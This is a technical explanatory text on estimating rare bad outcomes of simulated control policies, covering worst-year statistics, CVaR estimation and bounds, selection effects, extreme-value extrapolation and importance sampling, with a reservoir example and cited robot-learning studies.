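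Worst years from simulations of different lengths are not comparable. *Extreme value and record statistics in heavy-tailed processes with long-range memory* (2011) explains the classical result that independent draws are all equally likely to be the maximum. If an evaluator runs one copy of a policy for 100 years and an identical copy for 1,000, the longer run's worst year will have the higher cost with probability 1,000/1,100, or 91%. Doubling a simulation's length has an even chance of producing a new worst year. These figures hold for any continuous cost distribution. For a fair comparison, the evaluator can split the longer run into ten blocks of 100 years and average their maxima.

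The worst year of a simulated century is also a poor guide to how rare its cost is. In nine out of ten simulated centuries, the true frequency of a cost at least that high is between once in 34 years and once in 1,950 years. An evaluator who calls it "the 1-in-100-year cost" could be wrong about its frequency by a factor of almost twenty.

The next-worst years help show what kind of tail the policy's costs have. For a power law, according to *Theory of Financial Risk*, the largest value is typically about $2^{1/b}$ times the second largest, or 1.4 times for $b = 2$, however long the simulation. For the exponential policy, the expected gap between the two worst years stays at 10 million, so over 1,000 years the worst is only about 15% above the second worst. A single pair of years is weak evidence, but a list of the five or ten costliest years is more informative than the maximum alone.

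### How many years does it take to see a rare event?

If an event has probability $p$ each year, independently of other years, a simulation of $N$ years has probability $(1-p)^N$ of containing no such event. For a 1-in-100-year drought, a 50-year simulation has probability $0.99^{50} \approx 0.605$ of containing no such drought.

An evaluator who has seen no event can use the same formula to find the highest rate that is still plausible. Setting $(1-p)^N$ equal to 0.05 gives a 95% upper bound of

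$$p \le 1 - 0.05^{1/N} \approx \frac{3}{N},$$

where the 3 comes from $-\ln 0.05 \approx 2.996$. After 50 years without a drought, the bound is 5.8%, which rules out only droughts that come more often than about once in 17 years. The approximation is rough for very small samples. *REIN* (2026), a study of language models, applies the exact formula to questions that a model fails on every attempt. After 8 failures the model's chance of success could still be 31%, while $3/N$ would give 37.5%. After 64 failures the two agree closely, at 4.6% and 4.7%.

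The worst of $N$ simulated years falls short of the 99% quantile, the cost of a 1-in-100 year, only if all $N$ years do. The probability of this is at most $0.99^N$, which drops below 5% at $N = 299$, so it takes 299 years to have 95% confidence that the worst simulated year reaches that cost. It may well overshoot, since half of all 299-year simulations have a worst year rarer than once in about 430 years.

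Measuring a probability takes far more simulation than seeing the event once. If $K$ of $N$ years contain the event, the estimate $K/N$ has a standard error of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/N}$. For this to be 10% of $p$, the evaluator needs

$$N = \frac{1-p}{0.01\,p},$$

which is 9,900 years for a probability of 1%. Whatever the probability, the evaluator needs close to 100 occurrences.

| Event | Chance that 50 years contain none | Years for a 95% chance of at least one | Years for 10% relative error |
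|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 years | 0.5% | 29 | 900 |
| 1 in 100 years | 60.5% | 299 | 9,900 |
| 1 in 1,000 years | 95.1% | 2,995 | 99,900 |

These counts are for one known kind of event, but a policy may have several weaknesses, each exposed by a different condition. If there are ten independent conditions, each with a yearly probability of 1%, a 299-year simulation has only about a 60% chance of containing all ten. Combinations are rarer still: a drought that comes once in 100 years and an independent pump failure that comes once in 50 will coincide about once in 5,000 years. A simulation must cover about 15,000 years to have a 95% chance of including both in the same year. Statistical extrapolation and importance sampling can reduce the number of simulated years needed, but they require further assumptions.

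The usual 95% interval of plus or minus 1.96 standard errors is unreliable when events are few. *Probabilistic Performance Guarantees for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that such normal approximations can contain the true value less often than their nominal rate. In the extreme case of the 1-in-100 drought, an interval computed from one simulated century includes the true rate only 63% of the time, mainly because a century without a drought gives an estimate and a standard error of zero, and therefore an interval of no width.

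### Estimating CVaR from a few bad years

To estimate the CVaR of the worst share $\alpha$, sort the $N$ costs from lowest to highest as $C_{(1)}, \dots, C_{(N)}$, and let $k$ be $(1-\alpha)N$ rounded up. The estimate is

$$\widehat{\text{CVaR}}_\alpha = \frac{1}{\alpha N}\left[\big(k - (1-\alpha)N\big)\,C_{(k)} + \sum_{i=k+1}^{N} C_{(i)}\right].$$

The first term gives a fractional weight to the year at the edge of the tail. When $\alpha N$ is 1 or less, a single year fills the tail, and the estimate is the maximum.

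This happened when Hou, Chen and Rui (2026) evaluated *BCPPO*, a method that penalises actions whose predicted safety cost varies between five separately trained networks. They compared it with six other methods on five simulated robot tasks, training each method five times per task, which gave 175 policies. Each step added a small safety cost based on the size of the action, with an occasional extra penalty when the robot's sensor readings became unusually large. They ran every trained policy for 20 episodes with fixed seeds and reported the CVaR of the worst 5%, which, as they state, was the cost of the single worst episode.

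Twenty episodes are too few to reliably find a rare failure. A failure that occurs in 1% of episodes would not appear in 82% of such evaluations. After 20 episodes without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is 14%.

The invented policies show how unstable this estimate is. The table treats 20 independent years as the 20 episodes, with costs in millions.

| | Exponential | Power law |
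|---|---|---|
| True CVaR of the worst 5% | 40 | 45 |
| Average estimate from 20 years | 36 | 40 |
| Median estimate | 34 | 27 |
| Middle 90% of estimates | 20 to 60 | 13 to 99 |
| Chance that the estimate is too low | 69% | 78% |

The estimate is too low on average for any cost distribution. This follows from Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula, which defines CVaR as the minimum over $z$ of an expected value. On a sample, the evaluator chooses the minimising $z$ after seeing the costs, so the choice partly fits random variation in that sample. The average of these sample minima cannot exceed the true minimum.

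Studies of financial risk find the same direction of error. In tests on heavy-tailed data, *Estimating and backtesting risk under heavy tails* (2020) found that standard estimators tended to underestimate risk, and that CVaR needed a larger correction than a quantile at the same level. *Nonparametric estimation of conditional value-at-risk and expected shortfall* (2016) also found CVaR harder to estimate, with larger bias and overall error. CVaR is harder to estimate because it depends on how far years exceed a level as well as how many do, while a quantile depends only on how many.

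In a long simulation, the standard error of the estimate is roughly

$$\text{SE} \approx \frac{1}{\alpha}\sqrt{\frac{\text{Var}\big[\max(C - q,\,0)\big]}{N}},$$

where $q$ is the quantile at the edge of the tail. For the exponential policy, 1,000 years give a relative error of about 5% for the CVaR of the worst 5%. The formula fails for the power-law policy, whose costs have infinite variance. It is also useless for 20 episodes, because the spread within a tail is impossible to estimate from one observation.

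The *BCPPO* study counted policies that looked safe on average but not in the tail. Of the 175 policies, 18 met the budget on mean cost but exceeded it on CVaR, so the worst of their 20 episodes was over budget. Rare failures missed by the 20 episodes would raise this number. But the true mean cost of some of the 18 may also exceed the budget, since a mean over 20 episodes is noisy. The result shows that the pattern occurs in these tests, but it doesn't accurately measure how common it is.

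### Bounds that hold for any cost distribution

When an estimate is usually too low, an evaluator may prefer an upper bound that the true value probably doesn't exceed. Vincent, Feldman and Schwager (2023) give such bounds for the mean, a quantile, CVaR and the probability of failure in *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts*. They assume that rollouts are independent draws from one distribution and that the simulator matches the real system exactly, but they assume nothing about the shape of the cost distribution. Each bound holds with probability at least $1-\delta$, where the evaluator chooses the error rate $\delta$. All the examples below use $\delta = 0.05$.

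The bound on a quantile is one of the simulated costs. For level $\tau$, it is the $k$-th lowest cost, where $k$ is the smallest number for which

$$P\big(\text{Bin}(N,\tau) \le k-1\big) \ge 1-\delta.$$

Here $\text{Bin}(N,\tau)$ is the number of successes in $N$ trials with success probability $\tau$. For the 99% quantile and $N = 299$, the bound is the worst year, as before. With 1,000 years it is the fifth-worst year, although the sample's own 99% quantile is the eleventh-worst. The extra years make the bound depend less on one extreme year.

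The bound on the probability of failure is the largest value with at least a $\delta$ chance of producing as few failures as occurred in the simulation. With no failures, this gives the $3/N$ rule. With three failures in 1,000 simulated years, the estimate is 0.3% and the bound is about 0.77%.

The bounds on the mean and CVaR also require a cost ceiling $C_{\text{max}}$ that no year can exceed. Without one, a cost distribution could include a year so rare that the simulation almost certainly misses it and so expensive that it dominates the mean. Quantiles do not have this problem. With

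$$\epsilon = \sqrt{\frac{-\ln \delta}{2N}},$$

the CVaR bound is

$$\frac{1}{\alpha}\left[\epsilon\, C_{\text{max}} + \left(\frac{k}{N} - \epsilon - (1-\alpha)\right) C_{(k)} + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=k+1}^{N} C_{(i)}\right],$$

where $k$ is now the smallest index that keeps the weight on $C_{(k)}$ from being negative. This is the ordinary estimate with one change. It replaces a share $\epsilon$ of years at the cheap end of the tail with years that cost the maximum, in case the simulation missed them. Setting $\alpha = 1$ gives the bound on the mean.

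Suppose reservoir policy A from the earlier example runs for 1,000 years, ten of them with a drought, and no year can cost more than 2,000. As before, its mean is 110 and its CVaR of the worst 10% is 200. For $N = 1{,}000$, $\epsilon$ is 0.0387. The tail then consists of a share of 0.0387 at a cost of 2,000, a share of 0.01 at 1,100 and the remaining 0.0513 at 100, and the CVaR bound is

$$\frac{0.0387 \times 2000 + 0.01 \times 1100 + 0.0513 \times 100}{0.1} \approx 935.$$

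The bound is more than four times the estimate. It falls slowly as the simulation gets longer, even if droughts always make up exactly 1% of years:

| Simulated years | Bound on the mean | Bound on the CVaR of the worst 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 184 | 935 |
| 10,000 | 133 | 433 |
| 100,000 | 117 | 274 |
| 1,000,000 | 112 | 223 |

Most of this looseness comes from assuming nothing about the distribution. If the evaluator knew that every year costs either 100 or 1,100, bounding the drought probability would be enough. Ten droughts in 1,000 years give an upper bound of 1.7% on that probability, which limits the CVaR to at most about 269. But the evaluator would have to learn from a source other than the sample that 1,100 is the maximum, because a policy that costs 1,100 in ten simulated droughts could cost more in a longer one.

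The CVaR bound needs a long simulation for narrow tails, because it equals the ceiling, and so is uninformative, whenever $\epsilon$ exceeds $\alpha$. A useful bound requires at least 150 simulated years for the worst 10%, 600 for the worst 5% (the *BCPPO* study used 20 episodes), and about 15,000 for the worst 1%.

Vincent and colleagues checked their bounds on simulated robots with random starting positions. They computed each bound 1,000 times from fresh batches of 100 rollouts and compared it with the result of 10,000 rollouts. All four bounds held at least as often as guaranteed. The quantile and failure bounds were tight, while those for the mean and CVaR were somewhat loose. These tests used the 70% quantile and an error rate of 20%, so they confirm the mathematics but don't show how tight the bounds are for very rare events.

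Any of these bounds can be used as a safety test that accepts a policy only if the bound is below a stated limit. The test accepts an unsafe policy with probability at most $\delta$, but it may reject many safe ones. Suppose the limit is a 1% yearly chance of failure and the evaluator simulates the minimum of 299 years, so that a single failure rejects the policy. A policy with a true failure rate of 0.5% would pass only 22% of the time, and one with a rate of 0.1% would pass 74% of the time. Simulating more years mainly helps safe policies pass.

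### If the simulator is slightly wrong

The bounds can allow for a simulator that has too few bad years. Vincent and colleagues assume that, for any cost level, the share of real years above it exceeds the simulated share by at most a tolerance $d$. If $d$ is 0.005, the evaluator can bound the real 99% quantile by bounding the simulated 99.5% quantile, which takes 598 simulated years instead of 299. An evaluator who ignores the mismatch and simulates only 299 years is guaranteed 78% confidence instead of 95%.

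If the tolerance $d$ is 0.01, no number of simulated years can bound the real 99% quantile, because the simulator may leave out all of the worst 1%. The failure bound rises by $d$. For CVaR, the evaluator adds $d$ to $\epsilon$. A tolerance of 0.01 therefore raises the last bound in the table from 223 to 413, and further simulation can barely reduce it.

Vincent and colleagues tested one kind of mismatch by changing how much a simulated robot's starting position varied. The bound always held at least as often as their formula guaranteed. When the real variation was smaller than the simulated variation, the bound held more often than it did without the mismatch, because high costs became rarer. They acknowledge that choosing $d$ can be difficult. For a reservoir, 60 years of inflow records alone could not establish that $d$ is below 0.01, because a bad year that occurs 1% of the time would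 be missing from more than half of such records.

### Choosing the policy with the luckiest worst year

An evaluator often simulates many candidate policies and keeps the one that does best. Suppose 20 networks all have the exponential costs from before, and each is tested on its own simulated century. A typical network's worst year costs about 50 million, but the lowest worst year among the 20 is typically about 34 million, which is below the true 99% quantile of 46 million. For the power law, the typical and lowest worst years are 60 and 27 million. The selected network is no better than the others, and in another century its worst year would typically cost about 50 million again, or 60 million under the power law.

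Selection weakens the bounds too. If each of $m$ independent bounds holds with probability $1-\delta$, the lowest one may hold with a probability of only $(1-\delta)^m$. For 20 equally good policies and $\delta = 0.05$, this is 36%. Vincent and colleagues correct for it by computing each bound with the smaller error rate

$$\bar\delta = 1 - (1-\delta)^{1/m},$$

which is about 0.0026 for 20 policies. The minimum simulation length for bounding the 99% quantile then rises from 299 to 594 years per policy.

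The correction was tested on a simulated robot hand turning over an egg of uncertain density and friction. Each of 20 fixed plans was simulated 30 times to bound the 70% quantile of its cost, and the plan with the lowest bound was selected. Over 500 repetitions, the corrected bound held at least 80% of the time, as intended, while the uncorrected bound held less often than that.

The formula assumes separate random inputs for each policy, but the year-by-year comparisons recommended earlier need common random numbers, meaning the same inputs for every policy. If those shared years are mild, every policy looks too good. For shared inputs, Vincent and colleagues use $\delta/m$ as the error rate for each bound. With 20 policies this is 0.0025, and the minimum rises only from 594 to 597 years.

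A simpler remedy, which Hammler and colleagues used in the warehouse study, is to select a policy on one set of simulated years and evaluate it on another. No correction is then necessary, because the second set tests only one policy, chosen beforehand. If the evaluator chooses a different policy after seeing the results, the second set becomes part of the selection and is no longer a fresh test.

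Ranking all the candidates requires more comparisons than identifying the best one. *AnyRank* (2026), which ranks robot policies by mean performance, notes that the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of policies. Twenty policies make 190 pairs, and dividing the permitted error among them makes each comparison less likely to detect a real difference.

Deciding when to stop a simulation based on its results is another form of selection. An evaluator who reruns a 299-year test until it contains no failure will eventually approve any policy that can fail. A policy with a 1% failure rate has about a 40% chance of passing at least one of ten such tests. The bounds above require the evaluator to fix $N$ in advance and keep every result. Sequential methods, such as the procedure for comparing robot policies in *Beyond Binary Success* (2026), are designed to remain statistically valid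 when the evaluator checks results as they arrive.

### Dependent years and unrepresentative starts

The years of one long rollout are not independent, and bad years can cluster. Suppose 1% of years are drought years, but they come in spells that last three years on average. A new spell then begins only about once in 300 years. A 50-year simulation has about an 84% chance of containing no drought year, compared with 60.5% if the years were independent. A 95% chance of including one requires almost 900 simulated years instead of 299.

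Dependence makes the average less certain too. If the correlation between one year's cost and the next is $\rho$, and it fades geometrically over longer gaps, $N$ years determine the mean about as well as

$$N\,\frac{1-\rho}{1+\rho}$$

independent years. With $\rho = 0.5$, this is a third of $N$. The formula applies only to the mean, because costs can be weakly correlated in ordinary years and still cluster strongly in droughts.

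Independent rollouts avoid the problem. Each rollout counts as one observation, so the bounds hold however the years within it depend on each other. In the seasonal-reservoir study, taking the same scored year from every rollout would give 3,000 independent observations. To assess long droughts, an evaluator can instead use each rollout's total or its worst year, and the bound then applies to a three-year period.

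Independent rollouts can still give the wrong failure rate if they start in the wrong state. Suppose a reservoir can supply a town through one dry year but runs empty in a second consecutive one, and it refills in any year that isn't dry. If a fifth of years are dry, independently of each other, the reservoir runs empty in 4% of years. An evaluator who simulates a million separate years, each starting with a full reservoir, will never see it run empty and will put the 95% upper bound on the failure rate at 0.0003%. That bound is correct for years that start with a full reservoir, but the town needs the failure rate for years that start with whatever water the previous year left. Simulating a warm-up period before each scored year corrects the error.

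### Variation between training runs

Simulating one trained network, even for a million years, doesn't show how the network from the next training run will behave. In *Beyond Expected Return*, Flageat, Lim and Cully (2023) separated variation between rollouts of one policy from variation between training runs by running each trained policy 256 times and repeating the training with ten random seeds. The spread between rollouts of one policy differed greatly between training methods. With noisy actions on a four-legged robot, the typical deviation from the median return was about 0.9 for an evolution strategy and 119 for SAC, a gradient-based method.

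Flageat and colleagues measure spread with the median absolute deviation, which is the median distance of the results from their median. Like the interquartile range, it can miss rare disasters. Their motivating example is a robot that cooks an excellent breakfast 85% of the time and burns the eggs the other 15%. If all the excellent breakfasts score the same, the median absolute deviation is zero.

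The number of training runs limits any claim about a training method, just as the number of simulated years limits a claim about one policy. If one training run in 20 produces a network that fails in droughts, five runs will miss the problem 77% of the time, and it takes 59 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it. If none of five networks fails, the 95% upper confidence bound on the share of training runs that produce a failing network is still 45%.

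In the *BCPPO* comparison, CVaR varied widely between training runs. On one navigation task, the method's CVaR averaged 0.173 over five runs, with a standard deviation of 0.361. Hou and colleagues resampled the five runs to compute 95% intervals, which favoured their method on both return and CVaR in only three of 30 comparisons. They call five seeds a coarse basis for estimating uncertainty and note that the intervals do not correct for multiple comparisons. The intervals also omit uncertainty from the choice of test episodes, because every policy faced the same 20 test seeds.

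An operator who will install one particular network can ignore this variation, but needs many simulated years of that network.

### What to report

A useful report gives the worst year together with the information needed to interpret it. For the network that runs the town's reservoir, it might read:

Training produced twenty networks, and the operator chose one using a separate set of simulated years. The chosen network then ran through 3,000 independent rollouts, each with a warm-up followed by one scored year. Shortages exceeded 30% of annual demand in 12 of the scored years, which gives a 95% upper confidence bound of 0.65% on the yearly probability of such a shortage. The 95% upper confidence bound on the 99% quantile of annual cost is 38 million, the 21st-highest cost among the scored years. The network's three most expensive years cost 71, 52 and 50 million.

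The number of independent rollouts determines how rare an event the test could have found. Here, another kind of failure that never appeared in the test could still occur about once in 1,000 years. The two bounds each have 95% confidence, so the chance that both hold is at least 90%. If the report includes CVaR, it should give the number of years in the tail, and any bound on CVaR also requires the assumed cost ceiling. All of these figures describe simulated years, so the report should name the droughts, price spikes and breakdowns that the simulator can produce.

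The operator should also publish the 3,000 annual costs. Someone who has tested another policy for only 500 simulated years can then divide those costs into six blocks of 500 and compare the worst year in each block with the worst year in their own test.

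## Can rare years be estimated without simulating millions of ordinary ones?

A test of 3,000 simulated years will probably not contain a 1-in-10,000-year cost. An evaluator can estimate that cost by using *extreme-value theory* to extrapolate from the moderately bad years in the sample. Another method is *importance sampling*, which makes bad conditions more common in the simulator and then corrects for the change. Importance sampling can reduce the amount of simulation by a factor of 100,000 in favourable cases, while extrapolation usually saves much less. Either method can produce a precise-looking estimate that leaves out an entire kind of failure.

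### Extrapolating from moderately bad years

Extreme-value theory describes costs above a high threshold $u$. For a broad class of distributions, the share of these costs that also exceed a higher level $x$ is approximately

$$P(C > x \mid C > u) \approx \left(1 + \frac{\xi\,(x-u)}{\sigma}\right)^{-1/\xi}.$$

This is the *generalised Pareto distribution*. The scale $\sigma$ sets the typical size of the excess over the threshold, and the shape $\xi$ sets how slowly the tail thins out. At $\xi = 0$ the formula becomes $e^{-(x-u)/\sigma}$, an exponential tail. A positive shape gives a power law with exponent $b = 1/\xi$, and a negative shape gives a tail that stops at $u - \sigma/\xi$. If $\xi$ is 1 or more, the mean is infinite and CVaR does not exist.

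Davar, Godin and Garrido (2024), in *Catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning with extreme-value-theory-based policy gradients*, set out the usual fitting procedure. The evaluator chooses a threshold, subtracts it from every cost above it, fits $\sigma$ and $\xi$ to these excesses, and inserts the results into a formula for the quantity of interest. Maximum likelihood is one way to do the fit. Another is to match the mean $\bar Y$ and variance $S^2$ of the excesses, which gives

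$$\hat\xi = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 - \frac{\bar Y^2}{S^2}\right), \qquad \hat\sigma = \bar Y\,(1 - \hat\xi).$$

Suppose 50 of 1,000 independent simulated years cost more than 200, and their excesses over 200 have a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 64.5. The fitted shape and scale parameters are then 0.2 and 40.

With $\zeta$ for the share of years above the threshold, here 5%, the *return level* for $m$ years is

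$$x_m = u + \frac{\sigma}{\xi}\Big[(m\zeta)^{\xi} - 1\Big],$$

or $u + \sigma \ln(m\zeta)$ when the shape is zero. The CVaR of the worst share $\alpha$, for any $\alpha$ smaller than $\zeta$, is

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha \approx u + \frac{\sigma}{1-\xi}\left[1 + \frac{(\zeta/\alpha)^{\xi} - 1}{\xi}\right].$$

The table applies these formulas to a threshold of 200, a scale of 40 and three different shapes.

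| Shape | 1-in-100-year cost | 1-in-1,000-year cost | 1-in-10,000-year cost | CVaR of the worst 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 264 | 357 | 449 | 396 |
| 0.2 | 276 | 437 | 693 | 547 |
| 0.4 | 290 | 578 | 1,301 | 897 |

A sample of 1,000 years covers the 1-in-100-year cost well, and the three shapes give figures for it that differ by only about 10%. For the 1-in-10,000-year cost, the highest figure is almost three times the lowest.

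### Why the shape is hard to estimate

Different shapes produce almost the same costs just above the threshold. If the scale is adjusted to give each shape a mean excess of 50, about 6 or 7 of the 50 years above 200 are expected to exceed 300, whether the shape is 0, 0.2 or 0.4. The expected number above 400 is 0.9 for a shape of 0, 1.6 for 0.2 and 1.9 for 0.4. The evaluator therefore has to tell the shapes apart from one or two extreme years.

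In large samples, the maximum-likelihood estimate of the shape has a standard error of about $(1+\xi)/\sqrt{k}$, where $k$ is the number of years above the threshold. For a shape of 0.2 and 50 such years, the standard error is 0.17, so the 95% interval runs from about −0.13 to 0.53. That interval includes shapes that give the tail a ceiling and shapes that give it infinite variance. The resulting estimate of the 1-in-1,000-year cost is 437, with a standard error of about 69.

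A lower threshold would supply more years for the fit, but the Pareto formula may not hold there. Analysts often pick the threshold by eye from a plot, which is impractical if a training algorithm must repeat the choice thousands of times. Davar and colleagues automate the choice by testing goodness of fit at 20 candidate thresholds between the 79% and 98% quantiles. If none passes, the algorithm uses the plain average of the worst costs instead. Passing is weak evidence that the formula holds, because such tests rarely reject a wrong distribution when the sample is small.

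The moment-matching formula can never produce a shape estimate above one half, because $\bar Y^2/S^2$ is never negative. It will therefore understate the far tail of any policy whose true shape is 0.6 or 0.8.

Reading the quantile directly off the sorted costs is also imprecise. *Extreme Risk Mitigation in Reinforcement Learning using Extreme Value Theory* (NS, Wang and colleagues, 2023) points out that the variance of a sample quantile is inversely proportional to the square of the probability density there, which is very low in the tail. In the example with shape 0.2, estimates of the 1-in-1,000-year cost from 10,000 simulated years have a standard error of about 28 by direct reading and 22 with a fitted tail. For the same precision, the fit therefore needs a little over a third fewer simulated years at this level and about two thirds fewer at the 1-in-10,000-year level. Both figures assume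 that costs above 200 follow the Pareto formula exactly.

### When the sample lacks the mechanism behind the worst years

A fitted tail extends the pattern of the years in the sample, so it cannot account for a cause of loss that is absent from them. Suppose the costs above 200 in the example all come from water rationing, but about once in 2,000 years the reservoir runs empty and the town has to bring in water by road, at a total cost of 2,000. There is a 61% chance that 1,000 simulated years contain no such event. In that case, the fit puts the 1-in-10,000-year cost at 693 instead of 2,000, and the CVaR of the worst 0.1% at 547 instead of about 1,300.

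A goodness-of-fit test would not reveal the error, because every cost in the sample follows the fitted curve. The example is consistent with the theory, which guarantees a good approximation only for thresholds close to the highest possible cost. Here such a threshold would be above every cost in the sample.

The stored water levels may reveal a risk that is not visible in the costs. If the reservoir fell to 5% of its capacity in the costliest years, a slightly drier year would have emptied it, and the evaluator should simulate that case directly before trusting the extrapolation. The extrapolation can also overestimate costs. A fit with a positive shape parameter has no upper limit, so for sufficiently rare years it will predict costs that are physically impossible.

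### Training a policy on a fitted tail

Training a policy to minimise CVaR runs into the same shortage of tail data as evaluating one, and does so at every update. Davar and colleagues replaced the plain CVaR estimate in training with the fitted one. They first tried this on an artificial problem, where a single policy parameter set the scale of a generalised Pareto cost and the best value was known to be 0.4. Each update used 2,000 simulated costs to estimate the CVaR of the worst 0.2%, so the plain method relied on four costs. The fitted method approached the best value faster for all three shape values tested (0.4, 0.6 and 0.8), and its advantage was larger for larger shape values. But this was an ideal case for the method, because excesses over a threshold in a generalised Pareto distribution are also exactly generalised Pareto.

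Their more realistic test concerned a financial institution that has sold a stock option and wants to limit its losses. The policy was again a single number, the share of one type of risk to offset by buying other, expensive options. A brute-force search, with a million simulated price paths for each candidate share, found that the best share was about 0.60. The fitted method came closer to this value than the plain method did, especially when each update used only 1,000 paths, so that the worst 0.1% was a single path. Neither method converged to the best value, which Davar and colleagues attribute to bias in both estimates at finite sample sizes.

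This algorithm works only for policies with few parameters, because it changes each parameter separately and re-estimates the tail every time. *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning* (2026) removes the restriction. For a fixed threshold, the CVaR formula is a smooth function of the simulated costs, so automatic differentiation computes its gradient for all of a neural network's weights at once. The paper's hedging test uses a network with about 9,900 weights.

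In that test, a trader has sold an option that pays out only if a stock rises from 100 to above 140 within three months. This seldom happens without a sudden jump in the price, and the simulator produces about one jump every ten years. The researchers trained two networks on the same simulated markets, one with the plain CVaR estimate and one with the fitted tail. In 100,000 ordinary markets, both had a mean hedging error of −1.31, and their 95% quantiles were 6.23 and 6.11, respectively. The researchers then simulated 3,000 markets in which the option's payoff was among its highest 0.1%. In these markets, the fitted tail lowered the mean error from 17.49 to 10.03, the 95% quantile from 49.22 to 35.46 and the largest error from 114.27 to 84.36.

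According to the study, these results do not show an equally large reduction in overall risk, because it selected extreme markets by option payoff, and a policy's own worst losses may occur in other markets. In a separate comparison with four training runs per method, both methods were trained to minimise the CVaR of the worst 0.1%, and their results on that measure were similar after about 20 of the 50 training epochs. The fitted tail mainly helped by making progress faster and steadier early in training.

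NS and colleagues use the theory in a different part of the algorithm. Their method predicts a whole distribution of future rewards for every state and action, and models the tail of each with a generalised Pareto distribution.

Gao and colleagues use an algorithm that limits a high quantile of the cost, which it computes with the return-level formula. They set the formula's threshold at the mean cost, where the theory gives little reason to expect a Pareto distribution. They acknowledge that the fit can be poor when extreme and ordinary costs are close together. During training, the quantile level rises when the mean cost is above the limit and falls when it is below.

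The experiments compared the method with four others on eight simulated robot tasks, with six training runs each. It had the best result on seven tasks by the paper's own score, which divides the average return by the share of episodes that broke the limit, plus a small constant. The lead was narrow on some tasks, such as 0.250 against 0.245 for a four-legged robot. The score reflects how often episodes exceed the limit but not by how much, so it is poor evidence about rare, severe violations.

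### Making bad years more common

Importance sampling simulates from a *proposal* distribution $q$, in which bad conditions are common, instead of the original distribution $p$. Each rollout $\tau_i$ then receives a weight that corrects for the change:

$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\{\tau_i \text{ fails}\}\; w_i, \qquad w_i = \frac{p(\tau_i)}{q(\tau_i)}.$$

The indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the rollout fails and 0 otherwise. The estimate is correct on average as long as $q$ gives some probability to every failure that is possible under $p$.

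Suppose a drought occurs in 1% of years, and the policy fails in 10% of drought years and at no other time. The yearly failure probability is 0.1%, and plain simulation needs about 100,000 years to estimate it to within 10%. If the evaluator simulates a drought in half of all years, each drought year gets a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02 and each ordinary year a weight of 0.99/0.5 = 1.98. About 1,900 simulated years then give the same precision. Simulating only drought years would reduce this to 900, but the evaluator would miss any failures outside droughts, such as in a wet year with a broken pump.

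The same weights can correct a mean, a quantile or a CVaR if they change how much each year counts and leave its cost unchanged. Gao and colleagues reuse costs from earlier versions of a policy to enlarge their sample, and multiply those costs by the weights. This preserves the mean but can distort the tail they are fitting, because a cost of 300 with a weight of 0.1 becomes a cost of 30.

Importance sampling requires a simulator whose random inputs have known probabilities that the evaluator can change. The evaluator must also know which conditions to make more common. Davar and colleagues cite this requirement as a reason to prefer extreme-value theory for complex systems, where the evaluator may not know which conditions are dangerous.

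### The cross-entropy method

An ideal proposal would generate only failures, in proportion to their real probabilities. Every weight would then equal the failure probability $\mu$, so a single rollout would give $\mu$ exactly. Constructing this proposal requires knowing $\mu$, but an algorithm can approximate it in stages.

The *cross-entropy method* starts from a proposal close to the original distribution and simulates a batch of rollouts. It treats the worst few per cent as provisional failures, even if none of them is a real failure, and adjusts the proposal to make rollouts like these more likely. It then repeats the process with the new proposal until the provisional failures are real ones. At each stage it chooses the proposal's parameters $\theta$ to maximise

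$$\sum_{i\,:\,\tau_i \text{ provisionally fails}} w_i \,\log q_\theta(\tau_i),$$

which brings the proposal as close as possible to the ideal one for the current failure level, by a standard measure of the difference between distributions (the Kullback–Leibler divergence).

As a worked example, let a single normally distributed number, the year's inflow in standard deviations from its mean, decide whether a town runs out of water. It does so below −4.75, which happens once in a million years. The proposal is a normal distribution with an adjustable mean, and the worst 5% of runs count as provisional failures. With large batches, the stages are as follows:

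| Stage | Mean of the proposal | Provisional failure level | Share of runs that really fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −1.64 | 0.0001% |
| 2 | −2.06 | −3.71 | 0.4% |
| 3 | −3.95 | −4.75 | 21% |
| Final | −4.95 | – | 58% |

About 54,000 runs with the final proposal estimate the one-in-a-million probability to within 1%. Innes and Ramamoorthy (2022) note in *Testing Rare Downstream Safety Violations via Upstream Adaptive Sampling* that plain simulation needs $10^{10}$ runs for the same precision.

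### Why the weights degenerate over long rollouts

A real rollout depends on thousands of random inputs rather than one, and its weight is a product over all the time steps:

$$w(\tau) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \frac{p(x_t \mid s_{t-1})}{q(x_t \mid s_{t-1})},$$

where $x_t$ is the random input at step $t$ and $s_{t-1}$ is the state before it. The rest of the simulator cancels out of the ratio, so the evaluator only needs the probabilities of the inputs that the proposal changes. But a product of thousands of ratios can vary enormously even if each ratio is close to 1. A few rollouts then have nearly all the weight, and the rest contribute almost nothing.

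Suppose each day's rainfall is an independent normal number and the proposal lowers its mean by a tenth of a standard deviation. This lowers the yearly total by 1.9 of its own standard deviations. If a rollout lasts ten years but the failure depends only on the rain in the last one, the other nine years add only noise to the weight. Each of those nine years multiplies the number of rollouts needed by about 38, and together they multiply it by more than $10^{14}$. The evaluator can avoid this by changing the rainfall only in the last year, or by using a proposal that depends on the state, such as one that makes dry days more common only when the reservoir is already low.

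Innes and Ramamoorthy built a state-dependent proposal for an automated braking system. In their simulation, a car follows another that stops abruptly, and the following car crashes only if its neural-network obstacle detector misses the car ahead in many successive images. They avoided rendering realistic images by training a small model to reproduce how often the detector misses real vehicles at different distances, angles and degrees of occlusion. Their proposal changes the chance of a miss according to the distance between the cars.

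| Method | Final runs | Crashes | Estimated crash probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain simulation | 10,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Simple hand-made proposal | 1,000 | 748 | $4.8 \times 10^{-44}$ |
| Adaptive proposal | 100 | 52 | $5.0 \times 10^{-15}$ |

The hand-made proposal produced crashes in three quarters of its runs, but its estimate was lower by a factor of about $10^{29}$. Its crashes came from sequences of misses that are extremely unlikely under the original model, and it hardly ever sampled the more likely sequences that lead to crashes. A high share of failures therefore doesn't show that a proposal is good.

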